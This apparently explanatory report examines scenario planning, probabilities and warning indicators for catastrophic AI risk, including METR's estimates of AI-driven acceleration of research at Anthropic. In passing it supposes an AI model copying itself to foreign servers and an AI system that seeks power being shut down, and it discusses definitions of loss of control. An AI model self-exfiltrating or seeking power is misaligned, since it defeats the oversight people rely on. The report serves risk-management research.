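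Jackson and colleagues start with the threshold. They propose a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probability of another. Suppose a very simple network has one arrow, from "AI can write expert-level malware" to "yearly damage exceeds the tolerable limit". The chance that AI can write such malware is 30 per cent. If it can, the chance of excessive damage is 20 per cent, and if it can't, 2 per cent. The overall chance is then

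0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 7.4 per cent.

If a new test raises the chance that AI could write expert-level malware from 30 to 90 per cent, the overall chance that damage exceeds the limit rises to 18.2 per cent. A regulator that required extra safeguards when the overall chance was above 10 per cent would then have to act. The network can also be used in reverse. With the original figures, if damage exceeded the limit, there would be an 81 per cent chance that AI could write expert-level malware.

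A Bayesian network avoids the sudden jump from "safe" to "dangerous" in companies' thresholds, and new evidence can change its result gradually. But a realistic network needs many probabilities. A node with ten yes-or-no causes requires one for each of their 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and many of these combinations would have no data. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

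The two proposals are more similar than their names suggest, because Murray and colleagues also turn each of their attacks into a Bayesian network. They differ mainly in which decisions they suit. Murray and colleagues trace an attack step by step, which helps a company find the safeguard that would prevent the most damage. The network that Jackson and colleagues propose would combine many influences on one threshold, which would help a regulator decide whether a model has crossed it.

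How accurate the numbers need to be also depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues note in their paper on open problems that two models could disagree widely about yearly damage but agree on which of three safeguards works best. That agreement is enough to choose a safeguard, but not to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

### Whether to attach probabilities

Both proposals require probabilities, but people who work with scenarios disagree about whether to use probabilities. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that scenarios without estimates "cannot support real decision-making trade-offs". The Government Office for Science excludes likelihoods from its scenarios, saying that calculation can't resolve this kind of uncertainty.

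The best argument for using probabilities is that they affect which action is best even when an analysis leaves them out. Suppose exactly one of the three scenarios in the budget example will happen, and misalignment and concentrated power are equally likely. A has the lowest average loss if the chance of misuse is above 56 per cent, B if it is below 33 per cent, and C in between. A government that believed misuse had only a 10 per cent chance but chose C to limit its regret would accept an average loss of 5.8 instead of B's 4.75. It may have good reasons for doing so, but without probabilities it wouldn't know how much its caution increased the average loss.

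Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. As Murray and colleagues point out, a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage is clearly wrong if damage doesn't rise. A prediction of a "significant" rise is much harder to refute.

The best argument against assigning probabilities to scenarios is that governments will rely on them even when they are unreliable. People's estimates of extinction risk depend so heavily on how the question is worded that a precise figure may be worse than none. Mengesha and colleagues add that a low estimate can remove a scenario from planning. For example, the UK's national security risk assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. Either rule could easily exclude a new kind of AI catastrophe, whatever its true probability.

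They also cite the UK's preparations for a pandemic. Influenza was at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. Planners were right to rank a pandemic highly, but they prepared for only one kind. They could have made the same mistake without estimating any probabilities, so the example is weaker evidence against using probabilities than it seems.

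*On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (2023) describes how experts in many fields make critical decisions without calculating expected outcomes. They rely on methods that need no forecast, such as making a system more robust or quicker to react to surprises. Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries all combine probabilities with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. The researchers would like the same for AI, but acknowledge that it is hard to guarantee anything about systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

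A compromise is to calculate the probabilities at which the best choice changes before asking anyone for an estimate. In the budget example, if one adviser puts the chance of misuse at 35 per cent and another at 55, both should choose C, so the government does not need to settle their disagreement. If they say 30 and 36 per cent, they nearly agree but should choose different programmes, so more research into the likelihood of misuse would be worth paying for.

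This works only if the planners can estimate the losses well, and for AI catastrophes the losses are guesses too. If C's loss under misuse were 5 instead of 4, C would have the lowest average loss only when the chance of misuse was between 43 and 45 per cent. A government in that position would do better to find out how well a split budget works than to argue about probabilities.

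## Evidence on whether scenario exercises improve decisions

A scenario set that could in theory improve a decision may not do so when busy people spend a day discussing it. Companies adopted scenario exercises long before anyone tested them properly. By 1981, 38 per cent of the 1,000 largest US companies reported using scenario planning. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues searched the literature for experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement and found three, all with students as participants.

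People who say that an exercise "works" may mean any of four things. Suppose the household spends an evening imagining ways its car could fail. The family may enjoy the evening (satisfaction), come to think flat batteries are more common than they had supposed (changed beliefs), buy breakdown cover (a changed choice), or later miss fewer appointments (better results). Any of these can happen without the others. For example, the family could buy cover that turns out to be a waste of money. Most studies measure only one or two of the four, and few measure results.

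### Popular scenarios that made forecasts worse

One experiment found that scenarios had opposite effects on participants' satisfaction and their results. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand forecasts*, gave 68 business students the past 20 weeks of sales for six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's demand for each product, then decided how many of each to make with a total capacity of 750 units. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group saw only the sales figures, while the other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other.

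| | Students | Average forecast error (units) | Expected total sales (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 23 | 16.9 | 665 |
| Mild scenarios | 23 | 24.3 | 628 |
| Strong scenarios | 22 | 23.4 | 643 |

The students with scenarios made worse forecasts and worse production plans, yet they rated the scenarios' usefulness in forecasting at about 4.3 out of 5. The scenarios didn't make them more aware of uncertainty either. In all three groups, nearly every student underestimated how much demand varied.

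Demand for every product fluctuated randomly around 125 units, so the latest week's sales deserved little weight. All the groups gave them too much, and the scenarios increased their influence by about 43 per cent. Goodwin and colleagues think students paid attention to whichever scenario agreed with the latest figure and discounted the other. After a good week, for example, the optimistic scenario would have seemed to explain the rise.

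The experiment's design put scenarios at a disadvantage. The researchers generated the demand figures independently of the scenarios, so the stories about supplier disputes and promotions could only distract the students. Forecasting next week's phone sales is also very different from the usual purpose of scenario planning. Still, the high ratings suggest that feedback forms can mislead people about whether a workshop helped.

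### Confidence and other beliefs

Paul Schoemaker, a leading writer on scenario planning, proposed in 1993 that scenarios counteract one bias, overconfidence, with another, the conjunction fallacy. Overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow, but they may widen them to include an extreme outcome if a detailed story makes it seem more likely. Schoemaker tested this on MBA students, who forecast quantities such as their company's profit margin or market share. Their ranges became wider after they used scenarios, but the study had no control group.

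Kuhn and Sniezek did use a control group in 1996, and they found the opposite. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead. Those who had read scenarios were more confident than those who hadn't. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because of the control group, or because the MBA students knew more about their subject.

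Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) report in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that they ran an experiment similar to Schoemaker's and failed to reproduce his findings. In a reply to Schoemaker, they agreed that his 1993 paper had not directly tested the conjunction fallacy as the explanation. They also count the work of Phadnis and colleagues as a failure to reproduce the effect. Calling it a failure seems too strong, because Phadnis and colleagues measured how sure people were of a recommendation, not how wide a range they gave.

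Phadnis and colleagues studied three workshops that US transport agencies held to plan freight infrastructure for the next 30 years. The participants were experts such as transport executives, company owners and government planners. They answered a questionnaire a few days before the workshop, again after a morning spent on one scenario, and a third time after the whole group had discussed all three or four scenarios.

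At a port, the experts' average confidence in their recommendations was 81.1 per cent before the workshop and 81.4 per cent after it. At a state transport department, confidence didn't change significantly either. But 70 per cent of the individual judgements at the port and 55 per cent at the department did change, so the rises and falls in confidence largely cancelled out.

It is unclear how much of this the scenarios caused. The agencies wanted every expert's advice, so the researchers couldn't have a control group. Someone who is 85 per cent sure on Monday may say 75 per cent on Friday for no particular reason. The port's questionnaire had seven levels of confidence and the department's had four, which may partly explain why more judgements changed at the port.

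For rare disasters, it matters more whether people expect anything extreme to happen at all. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) changes the standard method of scenario planning to encourage this expectation, and reports that the new version was effective in a controlled experiment. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to catastrophe planning, but an expectation of surprises is only a belief. It helps if people prepare better as a result, and it could do harm if they start to treat every odd event as the beginning of a disaster.

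The reading material can also change participants' beliefs. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduates. Some received accurate but one-sided information about the business environment, which strongly affected their view of the future and the scenarios they wrote. Crawford (2021), in *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, found that even very small changes in the information could produce several biases. If an AI workshop opens with an alarming demonstration, participants may leave alarmed whatever scenarios they discuss.

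### How people say they decide

Some researchers ask participants about the quality or style of their decisions. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same facts are described as gains or losses. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions, so the framing result is more convincing.

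Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, gave a questionnaire to 170 people from ten US organisations before and after they took part in scenario planning. A comparison group of 44 volunteers filled it in twice without taking part. The scores are averages on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Style | Participants before | Participants after | Comparison before | Comparison after |
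|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3.78 | 2.71 | 2.97 | 2.96 |
| Intuitive | 2.91 | 4.02 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Dependent (seeks advice) | 2.85 | 3.57 | 2.89 | 2.96 |
| Avoidant | 2.36 | 1.67 | 2.31 | 2.77 |
| Spontaneous | 2.54 | 1.85 | 3.01 | 2.94 |

These changes are large, but they aren't obviously improvements. Bodin and colleagues welcome the shift from rational to intuitive decisions as a move towards more creative thinking. But the rational style was measured by asking people whether they double-check their facts and decide in "a logical and systematic way", and a minister might not want the officials who monitor dangerous AI systems to do less of either.

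The participants also started out scoring 0.8 points higher than the comparison group on the rational style. People with unusually high scores often score lower the next time, but this can't explain why the participants ended up below the comparison group. The questionnaire is supposed to measure lasting habits, which a few workshops seem unlikely to change by a full point. Participants may instead have repeated what the workshops encouraged, and Bodin and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given answers they thought desirable. Thomas Chermack, one of the three researchers, developed the planning method they were testing.

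Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso (2023), in *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*, used a stronger study design. They recruited 11 staff of a manufacturing company and 36 engineering students. Each participant had ten minutes to choose between two product designs, one of which might be more profitable and the other better for the environment. Participants then chose between two new designs. For this second choice, 28 also saw how each design would perform in two future scenarios, while the other 19 got only the standard report.

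After each choice, participants rated their own decision-making on seven practices, using a scale from 0 to 4. Participants with scenarios improved relative to the control group on six of the practices, with the largest difference, 0.46 points, for considering uncertainty. Their ratings for examining alternatives fell by 0.16 points relative to the control group. None of the seven differences was statistically significant, and for three of the six gains, both groups' ratings fell but the control group's fell further.

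Seven coin tosses would give at least six heads about 6 per cent of the time, and these seven results are less independent because the same people gave all the ratings. But a comparison of 28 people with 19 is likely to detect only large differences, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The experiment therefore leaves open whether scenarios have a moderate effect on how people rate their decisions.

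### What people choose

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) measured choices directly by asking people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, with several goals and much uncertainty about the future. Everyone used a computer tool that let them explore many strategies. One version presented the uncertainty as a forecast and the other as a set of scenarios.

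The two groups explored the strategies in similar ways, but people with scenarios were significantly more likely to choose robust ones. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

This is some of the best evidence that scenarios can change a choice, because they were compared with a forecast, which a planner might otherwise use. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the probabilities and on how much risk people should accept, as in the earlier choice between three AI safety programmes.

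Phadnis and colleagues also examined whether scenarios changed which investments experts favoured. After the morning session at the port, each expert had considered only one scenario. When an expert's group had voted an investment useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the changed judgements about that investment were more favourable, compared with 47 per cent for all investments. When the group had voted it wasteful, 69 per cent were less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. Some experts may have wanted their answers to match the votes they had just cast. But if the scenario itself changed their judgements, a workshop built around a single vivid story such as *AI 2027* could push people towards choices that suit that story.

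Scenarios had less effect on experts who had been completely certain of a recommendation. These experts changed 37 per cent of their judgements after the morning session, compared with 71 per cent for the port workshop as a whole. Part of the gap arises because someone who is already completely certain can't become more certain.

At the third workshop, 27 experts advised a federal agency on how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. Before the workshop, they favoured committing to specific projects, the least flexible option, in 65 per cent of their answers. Afterwards, they did so in 50 per cent. Support for the two most flexible options rose from 20 to 34 per cent.

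This result is weaker than it looks, partly because the 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people and the researchers' statistical test treated them as independent. The questionnaire also told the experts which options were more flexible. After a day of hearing how uncertain the future was, they could easily have guessed which answer the organisers might like. Without a control group, the researchers could not tell whether the experts had changed their minds or were giving the answers they thought the organisers wanted.

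### Whether organisations do better

Even a convincing exercise may leave an organisation's strategy unchanged. Gerard Hodgkinson and George Wright described such a case in 2002, and *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) compared it with a more successful one.

The failed exercise involved nine senior managers of a large company the researchers call Beta Co. In interviews beforehand, they said that relying on the company's main product was dangerous and that diversifying was dangerous too. The scenarios then made clear that new technology would eventually replace the product. None of the managers' alternative strategies worked across the scenarios, so the company carried on as before.

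In the successful case, managers at a Scottish whisky bottler realised that the company was bearing risks for its suppliers and its customers. It held large stocks of bottles and labels, and kept changing its production schedule to meet orders at short notice. Eighteen months later, a director said that the company had gone from being an independent bottler to managing the supply chain for its whole group.

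Wright and colleagues explain the difference with a theory of how people respond to stressful choices. If people see serious risks in every option and have no hope of finding a better one, they put off the decision, pass it to somebody else or exaggerate the merits of what they are already doing. The managers at Beta Co were doing all three before the exercise began, and the scenarios served only to "rub salt into a wound". Wright and colleagues suggest interviewing managers first to find out whether an exercise is likely to help.

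The explanation is plausible, but it is based on two very different companies, and the researchers seem to have applied it after they knew how both exercises had ended. They also count a change of strategy as success without showing that the whisky company made more money. The warning could still matter for AI, because officials who spend a day on a scenario in which no available policy works might conclude that AI is another department's responsibility.

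According to *Looking back on looking forward*, a review by the European Environment Agency, well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy because they contain irrelevant information, lack the support of the people who matter or have little connection with how the organisation makes decisions.

Other researchers have looked for benefits in companies' financial results. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found in 2001 that companies using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger companies may be more likely to use it. René Rohrbeck and Menes Kum improved on this in 2018 by comparing companies' preparedness for the future in 2008 with their performance in 2015, and found that the better-prepared companies did better. Profits in 2015 can't have caused preparedness in 2008, but good management could have caused both.

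Companies that use scenario planning can earn higher returns even if the planning has no effect, because well-managed companies may be more likely to use it. Suppose 100 well-managed companies each earn a 12 per cent return and 60 of them use scenarios, while 100 badly managed companies each earn 6 per cent and 20 of them use scenarios. The companies that use scenarios would earn 10.5 per cent on average, and the others 8 per cent.

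In their 2026 introduction to a special issue of *California Management Review*, Chermack and colleagues nevertheless write of scenario planning's "proven advantages". None of the four articles they introduce is an experiment. One analyses company reports, one is an insider's account of a case, and the other two propose ways to improve the method. They support the claim that scenarios lead to more flexible strategies by citing Phadnis and colleagues, whose work relies on the 27 experts at the federal agency. Four of the six people who wrote the introduction (Chermack, Crawford, Phadnis and Schoemaker) also carried out studies described here. Chermack and colleagues do call for better ways to measure the effects of scenario planning.

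### AI exercises and role-plays

There is even less evidence on AI exercises. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and companies competing to build powerful AI. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues published lessons from the game in 2024, based on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races to build AI made the simulated world less stable, and players often reached international agreements that later came under strain. The facilitators also thought the game gave players a better sense of how complicated AI governance is.

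These observations cover only what happened during play, and there was no comparison group of people who hadn't played. Repeating the game shows more reliably what tends to happen in it, but its rules and facilitators help produce those patterns. If the rules reward racing, there will be races in most of the 43 games. Finding out whether playing improves decisions would require studying the decisions players make when they return to work.

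Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises to help work out what might happen next in the story of *AI 2027*. This is a reasonable use that doesn't require a control group, but it provides no evidence that participants went on to make better decisions.

In 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day AI scenario exercise with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Participants' views at the end of such an exercise can't show that it changed their minds unless the organisers also know what the same officials would have chosen beforehand, or what similar officials who didn't attend chose. The UK health department's interviews about its scenarios were a useful check on the content, but they came closer to measuring satisfaction than choices.

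### From business choices to catastrophes

The studies of business decisions are still relevant to AI because some of the mental habits they examine aren't specific to business. In the demand experiment, students favoured the scenario that matched the latest sales figure. Officials might do the same with AI news, preparing for a sudden take-off after an impressive new model and for slow progress after a disappointing one. Goodwin and colleagues suggest giving the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios to separate groups so that neither gets ignored, which AI planners could do with little effort.

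The transport experts' move towards flexible options may not carry over to AI. Flexible options make sense when planners can wait to see how things develop and then act. A port authority that keeps its money in reserve can build a rail link once trade has grown. With AI, the time to act may be too short. If a government needs a year to train inspectors and a dangerous system spreads within a month, money kept in reserve cannot provide inspectors in time. In this case, a scenario exercise that made officials more flexible would have left them worse prepared.

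Worst-case scenarios could also affect decisions differently in AI exercises. In the fishery experiment, people with scenarios considered a full range of futures, so they could see what they would lose by being cautious if things went well. Many sets of AI scenarios deliberately leave out good futures. People who see only bad ones may favour protection no matter what they give up for it, and the fishery result doesn't show whether they would choose sensibly.

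Researchers will have to judge plans for the most severe outcomes by how they perform in simulated futures or smaller incidents. A manager who makes a poor forecast of phone sales finds out within a week and can do better next time, but people can't learn from an extinction and try again. Decades without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence that the preparations had worked.

### An experiment on an AI scenario set

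Some management scholars doubt that researchers can learn much about planning from experiments, because a laboratory removes the complexity that makes planning difficult. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that experiments and case studies answer different questions. They cite research by Pino Audia and colleagues on why successful companies fail to adapt. Audia's team first studied company records over time, then tested the explanation those records suggested by giving two groups the same management task with different information about past performance. People who believed that the company had done well were slower to see the need for change.

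An AI scenario set could have a similar test. Suppose several governments want to know whether the UK's five scenarios help officials to prepare for AI catastrophes. They could form teams of eight and assign them at random to three groups:

- One group spends a day on the five scenarios.
- One spends the day on a factual briefing with the same evidence about AI, the same facilitators and no scenarios.
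- One gets the five scenarios plus two variants of Take-Off, one with better security and the other with more cooperation.

The briefing group is essential because any day spent thinking about AI might improve officials' decisions. The group given the variants would show whether filling the gap around Take-Off makes a practical difference.

Before and after the day, each official would privately divide a fixed budget among a list of programmes, such as inspections, cyber defences and research on controlling AI. They would also estimate some probabilities, so the researchers could check for the kind of inflation Tetlock found. The main measure would be how well the budgets performed in futures the officials had never seen.

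An independent panel would write perhaps twelve such futures in advance. One might have very powerful AI that anyone can download, and another might have close international cooperation. In a few, nothing should go badly wrong, since otherwise the team most worried about catastrophe would always win. Before seeing the officials' choices, a second panel would estimate how much each programme reduces losses in each future. The researchers could then calculate the average and largest regret for every budget.

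Six months later, the teams would face an unannounced simulated incident. For example, an AI company might report that one of its models had copied itself to servers abroad. Researchers would record how long each team took to act, whether it contacted the right people, and whether its action would have contained the problem. This would test whether the effect lasts, which none of the experiments above did.

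The experiment would have to be much larger than most of the existing ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, with the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, each group needs about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

people. This assumes that they work alone. Members of a team influence each other, so eight people in one team provide less information than eight people working separately. If the correlation between teammates' results is 0.1, the researchers must multiply *n* by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7.

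| Difference to detect | People per group, working alone | People per group, in teams of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 standard deviations | 25 | 42 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 63 | 107 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 175 | 297 |

Detecting a medium-sized difference of 0.5 would take 14 teams per group, or 336 officials. One department would struggle to find that many, but several governments could run the same experiment and combine their results. Derbyshire and colleagues recommend repeating scenario experiments in different settings anyway, because a real effect should appear more often than not, even if it varies from place to place.

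The panels' estimates of losses would be open to dispute and would leave out catastrophes that nobody on either panel had imagined. But the researchers could sort the twelve futures by how closely each resembles the nearest scenario in the set. If the scenario teams beat the briefing teams only in the most similar futures, the exercise has prepared them for particular scenarios. If they also do better in the least similar ones, it has probably improved how they plan. If they do no better in either, a government could just as well hold the briefing instead of the exercise.

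## Choosing indicators that tell scenarios apart

Officials who have prepared for several scenarios still need to notice which one they are in. The Government Office for Science asks users of its scenarios how they would know which future they were moving towards, and what they would have to measure. Each of these indicators can have a trigger, a value at which someone has agreed to act.

An indicator for an AI scenario needs four properties. It must be more likely under one scenario than under the others, someone must be able to observe it, it must arrive early enough to act on, and someone must have decided in advance how to respond. A car's battery warning light has all four. It comes on far more often when the battery has a problem than when it doesn't, the driver can easily see it, it usually comes on before the car fails to start, and the driver knows to take the car to a garage.

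Early indicators tend to be weaker evidence than later ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces each risk from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model that could help someone make them, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A test that detects the model's ability leaves the most time to act, but the same ability is useful in medical research, so it is weak evidence that an attack will follow. A cluster of unusual infections is much stronger evidence, but it appears only after people are ill.

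### Weighing an observation

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should change a belief. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after = odds before × P(observation if the scenario is true) / P(observation if it is false).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a planner gives a take-off in AI capability a 20 per cent chance, which is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and considers two indicators:

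| | Weak indicator | Strong indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in a take-off | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability otherwise | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.2 | 6 |
| Odds after seeing it | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Belief after seeing it | 23% | 60% |
| Belief if it fails to appear | 17% | 10% |

Both observations fit the take-off scenario equally well, but the weak one is nearly useless as an indicator because it would probably happen about as often without a take-off. This is easy to forget when a news story matches a scenario one has just read.

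Ten weak indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, could together provide as much evidence as one strong indicator with a ratio of about 6.2 (1.2¹⁰), but only if they are independent given the scenario. Ten coding benchmarks that rise together because of one new training method provide little more evidence than one benchmark.

Some indicators that look strong have a more ordinary explanation. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This apparent acceleration could come from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and triples it every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold every year. Their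 combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

### Where to set a trigger

A low trigger catches more of the dangerous cases but causes more false alarms. Suppose planners measure how much faster AI progress is than it used to be, and that 20 of every 100 possible futures lead to a take-off. With some invented figures, and counting each false alarm as a cost of 1:

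| Trigger | Take-offs caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Total cost if a miss costs 2 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times faster | 19 | 40 | 42 | 50 |
| 2 times faster | 16 | 16 | 24 | 56 |
| 3 times faster | 8 | 4 | 28 | 124 |

The middle trigger is best if missing a take-off is twice as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the lowest trigger is best, even though two-thirds of its alarms are false. In general, if a miss is *m* times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile once the scenario's probability is above 1/(1 + *m*), which is 33 per cent when *m* is 2 and 9 per cent when *m* is 10.

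The same indicator can therefore have several triggers. A government might send in inspectors when progress is 1.5 times faster, because an unnecessary inspection does little harm, but wait for a higher figure before halting the training of new models.

False alarms also make people less willing to respond to later alarms. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that without a workable definition of "loss of control", people could both raise false alarms and miss real warnings. They found the term used in the literature for events that differ widely in severity and persistence. They separate "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, from "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and includes extinction. A trigger that refers only to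 "a loss-of-control incident" could apply to any of the three.

### Asking forecasters what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find good indicators systematically. It interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. They then named events, usually for three successive dates, that they thought were at least 10 per cent likely and would greatly change this estimate. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the best questions.

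Staff turned the suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the institute chose 11 for a longer survey and later added two more. The same superforecasters and 11 experts who were worried about AI took this survey, though each expert saw only some of the questions.

The institute scored each question by how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about extinction. Let *p* be someone's current estimate of the risk, *c* the probability they give the event, *q*₁ their estimate if it happens and *q*₀ their estimate if it doesn't. The score is

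[*c* × D(*q*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*q*₀, *p*)] / H(*p*),

where D(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) measures how far the answer moves the estimate, and H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) measures the uncertainty at the start. An event scores well if it is both reasonably likely and a reason to change one's mind. By this measure, the weak indicator in the earlier example removes 0.6 per cent of the planner's uncertainty, and the strong one removes 21 per cent.

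Here are the average scores for some of the questions:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response achieves little | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| AI revenue doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
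| By 2070, AI spending is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Among events that could happen by 2030, AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life ranked first with both groups. However, the superforecasters' score depends heavily on one person, who thought the event only 0.5 per cent likely but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. This person's score was 25 per cent, while the other seven averaged about 0.5 per cent. None of the differences between questions was statistically significant.

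The two groups would sometimes draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If there were still no aligned, highly capable AI in 2070, the experts would on average multiply their estimate of the risk by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have assumed that such a world would have no highly capable AI at all. People who plan to use the same indicator should therefore agree beforehand on what it would mean.

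The scores also don't measure whether an event comes early enough or whether anyone can do something about it, which are two of the four properties. The superforecasters' top event is informative, but it comes too late to serve as a warning because a million people would already have died.

The method still seems better than relying on popular questions. Interview questions that would have answers by 2030 scored nine times higher on average than widely followed AI questions on forecasting platforms. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast ten of the project's questions. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, from 2030 onward, whether forecasters change their minds as they expected to.

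### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most closely watched indicator at the end of 2026 is how much AI speeds up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work inside the company. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

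Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on an index combining many benchmarks became 1.9 times faster, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it.

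These measurements may get worse just as they become more important. Models increasingly score close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Other possible indicators have their own problems:

- Staff surveys. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of how staff used AI gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.
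- Code output. Readers of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, discussed whether more code means faster research. If coding and other work each take half of researchers' time and they need both in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double their output. One reader could test more product ideas than before, but found good ones about as often.
- Sudden jumps in capability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses the large jump that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that people had made the underlying advances without significant help from AI, but that it could not publish much of the evidence.

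Anthropic had tied a trigger in its policy to the speed of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the trigger is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of Anthropic's report called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already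 crossed the threshold.

A trigger therefore needs a rule for uncertainty as well as a number. Treating METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a probability range gives a roughly 40 per cent chance that the true figure was above 2. A company that acts only when its best estimate reaches 2 would wait, but one that acts when there is a 25 per cent chance that the figure has passed 2 would act now.

Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by early November. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Acting on a forecast gives people more warning, but outsiders can't check a forecast as they could check a measurement. In this case they can't check much of the measurement either, because Anthropic redacted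 most of the evidence METR found most informative.

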